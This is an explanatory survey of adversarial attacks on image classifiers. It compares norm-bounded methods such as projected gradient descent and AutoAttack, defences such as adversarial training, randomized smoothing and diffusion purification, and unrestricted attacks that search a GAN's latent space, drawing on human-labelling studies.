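# Unrestricted and norm-bounded adversarial attacks on image classifiers: latent-space, frequency-space and view-based methods compared

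## What a norm bound allows and what "unrestricted" means

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "stop sign". It receives the picture as a row of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (as much as the format allows). The network uses them to compute a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one.

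An adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that a classifier gets it wrong while people still see the correct class. The problem is older than modern image recognition, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points to work on spam filters from 2004. Research on images grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely altered photograph could make a neural network name the wrong object. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives a typical case. A network recognised a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. When Guo, Qian and colleagues changed the picture's values by no more than 4/255 each (about 1.6% of the full range), the network put it in a different category, although people could not see the change.

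The robin was made by a norm-bounded attack, which must keep the altered picture within a fixed distance of the original. Since about 2018, other work has dropped that limit on pixels. These attacks recolour a wall, generate a new picture or move the camera. Researchers call them unrestricted, which is slightly misleading because many of them restrict something else.

### What the attacker may do and know

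A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model under attack (the victim model). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

Attackers' knowledge of the model varies more. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute how to change each pixel value to make an error more likely. An attacker with query access can only send images and read the replies, which may contain confidence scores or just the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST, so this restriction is less of a handicap than it sounds. A transfer attack may need no queries at all. The attacker builds adversarial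 examples on a surrogate model they can inspect and hopes the target model makes the same mistakes, as different networks often do. In grey-box settings, the attacker knows only part of the system. For example, *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on face recognition, includes an attacker who has the model but does not know what defence its owner has added.

Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once someone learns how it works. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything except secrets that are easy to replace. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a weaker one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

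Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks differ in the third part, capabilities. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays inside the defence's stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5, a picture that lies further away and fools it shows that the claim is narrow but does not disprove it.

### Measuring the size of a change

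Norm-bounded attacks need a measure of distance between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. Nearly all use the L_p family. With $n$ values per image,

$$\|x'-x\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x'_i-x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Three members of the family dominate:

$$L_0=\#\{i: x'_i\neq x_i\},\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|.$$

L0 counts how many values differ, regardless of the size of the difference. It is grouped with the Lp norms by convention, since the general formula is undefined at p = 0. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels instead of values, counting a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed. L2 is straight-line distance, and it can stay small when many values change slightly. L∞ is the size of the largest single change, so an attacker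 with an L∞ limit may alter every value by up to that limit.

Two harmless edits show how differently these measures behave. The first brightens a 224 × 224 photograph by adding 0.01 to every value (assuming none was above 0.99). The second takes a picture with a black left half and a white right half and moves the boundary one pixel to the left, which turns a column of 224 pixels from black to white.

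| Edit | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to every value | 50,176 (all of them) | √150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 3.88 | 0.01 |
| Move a black-white edge by one pixel | 224 (0.4%) | √672 ≈ 25.9 | 1 |

Neither edit makes a difference to a person. Under the limit of 4/255 from the robin example, the brightening is allowed, but the moved edge exceeds the limit by a factor of 64. An L∞ bound would have to be 1 to admit the moved edge, and a bound of 1 admits every picture the format can hold. An L2 bound of 25.9 would also admit the moved edge, but it would let an attacker turn a solid block of 14 × 16 pixels from black to white.

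Moving a real photograph changes the values at nearly every pixel, so L0 grows as well. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32 × 32-pixel thumbnails that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and L∞ was at least 0.87. Both thumbnails looked much like their originals, but a classifier mistook the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck.

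Such errors are common. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel transformation, chosen without searching for a weak spot, fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. Newer and much larger models still have this problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a tiny camera rotation that shifts the image by one pixel. This significantly changed leading models' internal representations of about 40% of test images.

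Two pictures can look alike and lie far apart. Sharif and colleagues tested whether pictures can also lie close together and look different. They asked 399 online participants to choose the best of ten labels for each picture. For L0, a member of the team edited handwritten digits by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, about as much as published L0 attacks change. Participants labelled 95% of the original digits correctly and 3% of the edited ones. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm altered small colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 93% to 57% at an L2 distance of 6, and from 91% to 36% at an L∞ distance of 0.1.

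The result for the digits is more worrying, because it holds at a budget that real attacks use. The result for the photographs needs more care, because the budgets are large. A thumbnail has only 3,072 values, so an L2 distance of 6 amounts to a change of about 0.11 in each. That is more than ten times the change in the brightened photograph, whose L2 distance was 3.88. An L∞ of 0.1 is six times the robin's limit. Sharif and colleagues concede that a tighter bound might well have kept the pictures recognisable, though it would also stop some attacks from working. They argue only that the bound alone does not guarantee that adversarial examples look right, not that published ones look wrong.

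### Why researchers asked for a wider threat model

A norm bound is meant to keep the change to an image too small to notice. It also lets the altered image keep the original's label without a person checking it: if the original shows a robin and the change is small enough, the altered image shows a robin too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It explains much of the norm's popularity, because it allows a computer to score thousands of attacked images overnight.

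Gilmer and colleagues objected that the resulting game had little to do with security. Well over fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker starts from a random test image and can make only a small change, measured in an L_p norm, but they could not find one convincing real case in which an attacker needs the change to be undetectable. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. NIST reports supporting evidence from the field. Among 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was unsure, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing anything.

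*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that a panel of human judges agreed unanimously on whether it showed a bird or a bicycle. The defending model had to label the image correctly or abstain, and a single confident mistake counted as a defeat. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required them to classify 80% of a set of clean images correctly. Part of the motive was that protection against one kind of change does not carry over to others. A model that resists small changes to all pixels may still fail on a slightly rotated image.

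Carlini and colleagues call the L_p threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is exact enough to measure and because a model that fails even under it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. Most researchers seem to agree, at least in practice, since *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) still describes norm-bounded testing as typical.

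### Two definitions of "unrestricted"

Once the norm is gone, something else has to say which pictures count. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, let people decide. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of pictures that look legitimate to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give to picture $x$, $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives, and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of test images. The norm-bounded examples are then

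$$\mathcal{A}_p=\{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid \exists x'\in\mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted ones are

$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Here, unlike in the distance formulas, $x'$ is the original picture and $x$ is the attacked one. A norm-bounded example lies within ε of a test image that the classifier labels correctly. People give both pictures the same label, but the classifier gets the new one wrong. An unrestricted example is any legitimate-looking picture on which the classifier and people disagree. Every norm-bounded example also meets this condition, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$.

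The second set is very large. It includes images that a generative model has made from scratch, which Song and colleagues use to attack classifiers. It also includes every ordinary test photograph that the classifier gets wrong, even with no attacker involved. Gilmer and colleagues would accept this, because they consider it a valid attack to submit natural photographs until the classifier gets one wrong.

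Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such attacks on human observers, draw the line much more tightly. They start from a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker applies a transformation that no L_p limit on pixels characterises and obtains $x'$. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

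1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to $x'$ is the one they most often give to $x$.
2. Attack success: the classifier gives $x'$ a different label from that one.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]|\le\Delta$, where $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks. In other words, people rate altered pictures, on average, about as suspicious as real ones. In their own analysis Δ is 0.2.

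The third condition compares altered pictures with real ones because people also suspect genuine photographs of being altered. ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of this research, contains many old, badly lit, low-resolution images, and an altered picture only has to look as natural as those. The condition uses averages over pictures drawn from the collection, so it seems to describe an attack's output as a batch better than it describes any single image.

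The definitions differ on ordinary cases. In each row below, the classifier mislabels the image, but people still see the correct class.

| Picture | Norm-bounded, Song and colleagues | Unrestricted, Song and colleagues | Unrestricted, Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with faint noise, within ε | Yes | Yes | No, a pixel norm defines the change |
| Photograph with a recoloured wall that nobody suspects | No | Yes | Yes |
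| Photograph with obvious retouching | No | Yes, if people accept it as a legitimate picture | No, people notice |
| Digit that a generative model made from scratch | No | Yes | No, there is no original |
| Untouched test photograph | No | Yes | No, there is no attack |

The disagreement over images made from scratch is minor. Fazlija and colleagues leave them out for simplicity, since there is no original whose label the attack could preserve. The disagreement over whether the change must go unnoticed is more serious because it concerns the purpose of an attack, and the examples of the pirate's boxing match and the recoloured wall support opposite answers.

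### Keeping the class and hiding the change

Semantic preservation and imperceptibility are easy to confuse because a tiny norm is meant to ensure both. An edit preserves semantics if the picture still shows the same class, such as a robin, and it is imperceptible if nobody notices that the picture has been altered. Drawing a moustache on a robin keeps the class, but the edit is obvious. The edited digits of Sharif and colleagues probably show the opposite failure, an unnoticed edit that changes the class. Participants gave them the wrong label with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, so they presumably took them for ordinary handwritten examples of a different digit.

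Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a strong form of imperceptibility, in which nobody can detect the change even by comparing the input with the original, from a weaker form, in which the input merely looks real. A wall changed from cream to pale green fails the comparison, but a viewer who never saw the cream version has no reason to suspect anything. The third condition of Fazlija and colleagues requires only the weaker form, so large changes of colour can pass it. Researchers checking an attack therefore have to decide whether to ask people what the image shows or whether someone has altered it. The first question tests whether people still recognise the class, and a good result on it is no evidence that the alteration goes unnoticed, or vice versa.

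### Unrestricted in pixels only

"Unrestricted" means only that an attack has no bound on the pixel norm of its changes. Many of these attacks change a generative model's latent code, the compact list of numbers from which the model produces an image, but let the code move only a short distance, often measured with an L_p norm. Fazlija and colleagues explicitly count such attacks as unrestricted because a small step in the code can alter thousands of pixels by any amount. Other attacks limit how much they change an image's frequency components, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the picture, or how far the camera can move around an object.

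These limits have no common unit. An ε of 0.1 sets three unrelated limits when applied to pixel values, a latent code and frequency coefficients, and a camera range of 30 degrees has no ε. Two attacks with the same success rate may therefore have had very different amounts of freedom, and we cannot tell from the size of the permitted change which victim model is more fragile.

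## The norm-bounded case: projected gradient descent and the defences built against it

A norm-bounded attacker searches for an image within ε of the original that the network misclassifies, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD both to attack networks and to train networks to resist attack. Much of the later work on norm-bounded robustness builds on theirs.

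### Projected gradient descent

The attacker first needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The network that recognised the robin with 98.23% confidence had a loss of 0.018. At 10% confidence, its loss would have been 2.3. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

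The gradient tells the attacker which way to adjust it. It contains one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers. PGD then repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed changes, and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the allowed region (the ε-ball) if a step takes it outside.

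The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the full α, either up or down. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so changing an unimportant pixel doesn't reduce how much an important one can change. Projection under L∞ moves any value more than ε from its original back to the nearest permitted level. Under an L2 limit, the attacker follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε.

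With ε = 8, a pixel at grey level 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the step size is 2 and brightening the pixel raises the loss each time, the first four steps move it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays as long as the gradient keeps its sign. The sign can change because thousands of other pixels are moving at the same time, and the pixel then drops back to 106. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε, so it would move the pixel straight to 108 without later steps to correct the move.

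Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They took seven steps in training and twenty in their hardest test, from a random starting point inside the ball. The extra steps matter for a pixel that starts at 92, since seven steps of 2 take it only to 106.

PGD may miss the highest-loss image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different images but at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

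### Adversarial training

If PGD finds nearly the worst picture, a network can learn from it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss for each training image $x$ with label $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, updates the parameters on the attacked images, and repeats. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily.

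The inner attack has to be strong. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to classify the narrow range of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class.

On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

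Robust networks still lose accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that they were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Training is also slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation needed for each training iteration by nine.

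### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

For a few years, designers tested their own defences, typically using PGD with settings they chose themselves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that the results could be badly wrong and identified two weaknesses in PGD.

The first is the fixed step size, since the best value differs between networks and the loss often stops rising after a few steps. The second is the cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel at level 100 stays at 100. Large output scores are enough to cause this. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes no prediction but makes the gradient round to zero. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published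 defence by a constant, PGD, which had been ineffective against it, began to work.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its range to the other, and halve the step when progress stalls. One of them keeps the cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, whose basic form is

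$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}}-s_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the network's score for the correct label, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ its best score for any other label, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ its highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike, so the trick no longer helps. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients altogether and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

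Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack with the new loss. This counts against the conjecture that PGD is as good as any gradient attack, at least for PGD as people were running it. The model of Mądry and colleagues was much more robust than most, and its accuracy fell only to 44.04%.

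AutoAttack became widely used because it requires no tuning by the designer of a defence, so nobody can weaken it by accident, and results from different laboratories are comparable. RobustBench reports an AutoAttack score for every entry. But accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may fool the classifier on more images, and Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test".

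*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained network that flattens small variations in the network's internal values. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 record holder raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the flat operation also gives attackers no gradient to follow. RobustBench now lists an accuracy of 73.10% under an attack that works around this, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. A second network showed the same pattern, rising from 71.07% to 72.08% and then falling to 68.94%.

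### The best scores so far

Bartoldson and colleagues achieved the 73.71%, at ε = 8/255, with a large network trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images from a generative model. In April 2026 it still led the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, which had no entry from after 2024. The highest published figure appears to be 74.97%, from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025. This is 1.26 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result, while the 3.9-point improvement they report is over an older record of 71.07%. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, but much of the gain seems to come from longer training, since the same transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes over the data and 74.97% after 10,000.

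On ImageNet, the usual limit is half as large, ε = 4/255. The best RobustBench entry that Bunzel found scores 62.12%. The leaderboard is missing at least one stronger result. In 2024, a very large transformer trained on a web-scale image collection beat the record of the time by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%.

The score has therefore risen slowly since 2024, while scores on most other AI benchmarks rose quickly. Recent work has done more to question what the score means than to raise it.

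### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, so the network may withstand every known attack and still have an adversarial example right next to every test image. Randomized smoothing provides a robustness guarantee for perturbations measured in L2 distance. Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave the method its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

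Start with any classifier $f$. To label an image, make many copies, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classify them all and return the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The label provably stays the same for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

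where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $d$ does best when the boundary between the labels is a flat plane at right angles to the move. Even then, $p_A$ falls no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma)$, and these bounds are equal at $d=R$.

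Suppose that σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ ≈ 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ ≈ −2.326, so

$$R\approx 0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx 1.16.$$

At that distance, both worst-case probabilities have reached 0.5, and the winner is no longer certain.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, it allows each value to change by about 0.003, or three quarters of one grey level. The brightened photograph, at an L2 distance of 3.88, falls outside the radius, and so does a change of a single pixel from black to white, at a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer values, so the same radius allows an even change of about five grey levels. More noise widens the radius for given probabilities, but it makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$.

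The exact values of $p_A$ and $p_B$ are unknown, so the user estimates them by classifying thousands of noisy copies of the image. Each prediction therefore takes thousands of times as much computation, and the guarantee has a small chance of error, which the user chooses in advance. The guarantee covers every attack within the certified radius, including attacks not yet invented. It ensures only that the label does not change, so if the original label is wrong, every image within the radius gets the same wrong label.

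*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes randomized smoothing from Gaussian noise on pixels to other kinds of randomness, and uses it to defend against attackers who corrupt training labels.

### Purification

Purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. *DiffAttack* (2023) traces the method's history through several kinds of generative model, each trained on ordinary images and used to make a suspicious image more like them. Most of the recent versions use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

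*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a measured amount of noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's faint pattern so that the diffusion model does not restore it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain that the amount is hard to choose because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much erases the object as well. DiffPure also relies on the attack resembling faint noise. Its designers acknowledged that it could not defend against colour changes and was too slow for real-time use.

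Purification is hard to test fairly. An attacker has to compute a gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the gradient tends to vanish or explode. The noise is also random, so a change that works on one run may fail on the next. *DiffAttack* reports that standard automatic attacks failed against these defences for such reasons, and that an attack designed for them succeeded. Testers now commonly average the gradient over many random runs. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports that Lee and Kim's own purifier kept 42.15% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 under attacks adapted to the defence. That is 20 points below the best adversarially trained entry on RobustBench, but the comparison is rough because the classifiers and attacks differ.

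### When people misread the picture too

All these scores rest on the assumption that a picture inside the ball still shows what the original showed. Sharif and colleagues had found that people failed to recognise pictures changed by an L∞ distance of 0.1, but this is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so that limit might still have been safe.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, fitted a curve to the results and extended it. The curve levelled off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They wanted to know why robust accuracy would not rise further.

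AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled those attacked images, as did GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, almost exactly where the curve levels off.

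Some of these thumbnails are hard to recognise even without an attack, so the three people labelled the clean versions too. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like another animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

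This is good evidence that the standard ball contains pictures whose class has changed for people too, but the exact share is uncertain. The panel had only three people, all of whom knew the purpose of the study, and they saw the clean versions second, after some practice. The pictures also came from attacks on a single, unusually robust network. This probably matters a great deal, because a faint pattern that means nothing to people is enough to change an ordinary network's output, but an attack on a network that ignores such patterns has to alter the depicted object. If so, the benchmark becomes less valid as the networks tested on it become more robust.

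Later evidence also supports this, though it is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two pictures that an attack had changed by at most 8/255. The audience chose from a short list of classes and consistently picked the same wrong answers as the model.

### What a norm buys

The same note shows why researchers still use the norm despite this. An earlier paper had reported breaking a defence almost completely on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but the note found that the attack had changed pixels by far more than the stated limit. Within the limit, the defence had a robust accuracy of more than 20% in a preliminary test. Anyone with both images can check the size of the change by subtracting one from the other and finding the largest difference, but there is no such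 check for whether a picture looks natural.

A fixed limit also makes scores comparable. RobustBench lists the network from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% and the one from Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%. Both were tested with the same attack under the same limit, so the difference is real progress on that task.

A norm bound also makes it possible to prove robustness, since a proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may do. One network in the RobustBench table has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The true value must lie between the two, so no future attack at this ε can lower its robust accuracy by more than another 0.4 points. Making the proof possible greatly reduced the network's accuracy on clean images, which is only 44.73%.

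The norm's weakness is that it matches human perception poorly, and training against norm-bounded attacks does not seem to fix this. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four ImageNet networks trained at ε = 4/255 and used a generative model to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with them about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks, but the similar rates show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Another 17 robust networks allow a fairer comparison, because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

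## Searching the latent space of a GAN for misclassified images

Song and colleagues wanted to know what an attacker could do without a photograph to start from, which projected gradient descent requires. For example, the attacker might manufacture a new stop sign, with a different font or size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not, instead of putting stickers on a real one. In 2018 the usual tool for making realistic pictures was a generative adversarial network (GAN). Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs, so the attacks below are mostly of historical interest. However, later attacks still face the same problems with counting successes and checking labels.

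### A GAN with a label as input

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a randomly drawn latent code $z$ into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A plain GAN trained on handwritten digits generates digits, but the user cannot choose which digit it produces.

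Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $g(z,y)$ also takes a label $y$. A third network, the auxiliary classifier, learns to predict the class of real and generated images, and training penalises the generator when this network cannot recover $y$ from the generated image. If $y$ is 7, the generator should produce a seven, and $z$ determines the rest of the image, such as the digit's slant.

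The attacker has no nearby test image to supply the correct label, so they have to use the class requested from the generator, even though the generated image may show something else.

### The search objective

The attacker chooses a source class, which people should see, and a target class, which the victim model should return. They draw a random code $z^0$, keep all the networks fixed, and change the code by gradient descent to minimise

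$$J=J_{\text{err}}+a\,J_{\text{near}}+b\,J_{\text{class}}.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term makes the victim err:

$$J_{\text{err}}=-\log f\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the victim classifier assigns label $y$ to image $x$. This expression is the cross-entropy with the target label in place of the correct one, so lowering it makes the target more probable. The attack is white-box because the gradient has to pass back through the victim and the generator to reach the code. In the untargeted version, the most probable wrong label replaces the target.

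The second term keeps the code near its random start:

$$J_{\text{near}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\ |z_i-z^0_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

The code has $m$ entries, and each can move by ε without penalty. With ε = 0.1, an entry that starts at 0.50 can move freely between 0.40 and 0.60, and at 0.75 it adds 0.15 to the sum. This limit is soft, unlike the edge of an ε-ball, so the search may exceed it if the other terms improve enough. The limit is mainly meant to keep the images varied. Without it, the search might reach the same image for a given class from every starting point.

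The third term is meant to hold the intended class:

$$J_{\text{class}}=-\log c\big(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big),$$

where $c$ is the auxiliary classifier. The hope is that $c$ and the victim make different mistakes, so that a picture that $c$ still labels correctly probably looks right to people too. Song and colleagues gave this term a weight of 100 for colour photographs but a weight of 0 for MNIST, a collection of small grey handwritten digits. In all their MNIST experiments, then, only the generator's own training and the short distance from $z^0$ kept a seven looking like a seven.

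A variant adds pixel noise to the generated picture:

$$g(z,y)+\epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The search adjusts both $z$ and $\tau$, which has one entry per pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. This limit was 0.03 for the colour photographs and 0.3 for MNIST, which is almost a third of the way from black to white and hard to call small. The variant also links unrestricted and norm-bounded attacks. If the "generator" simply looks up test images by number and the code is fixed at its starting value, the search can adjust only the noise, which makes it much like PGD.

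### What the success rate counts

Each search runs for 100 to 500 steps. If the victim then returns the wanted label, the attacker keeps the picture. Otherwise the attacker discards it and starts again from a new random code, repeating until a search succeeds. Every picture in the results therefore fools the victim, so the usual attack success rate is 100% by construction. Song and colleagues instead define the success rate as the share of these pictures in which people see the source class, so it measures semantic preservation.

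Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each picture. They could choose "N/A" if a picture looked illegitimate or fitted no class. The majority vote counted as the correct label. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

The discarded searches make the rates hard to compare with those of other attacks. Suppose one search in ten fools the victim and workers confirm 88% of the resulting pictures. The reported rate would be 88%, although only 8.8% of searches produced a valid adversarial example. A defence that made the search ten times harder would get the same score as one that did nothing. PGD results include failures because they are calculated over every test image. Failed searches may not matter to an attacker with time to spare, but Song and colleagues don't report how many there were, so readers can't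 tell from the rates which victim was harder to fool.

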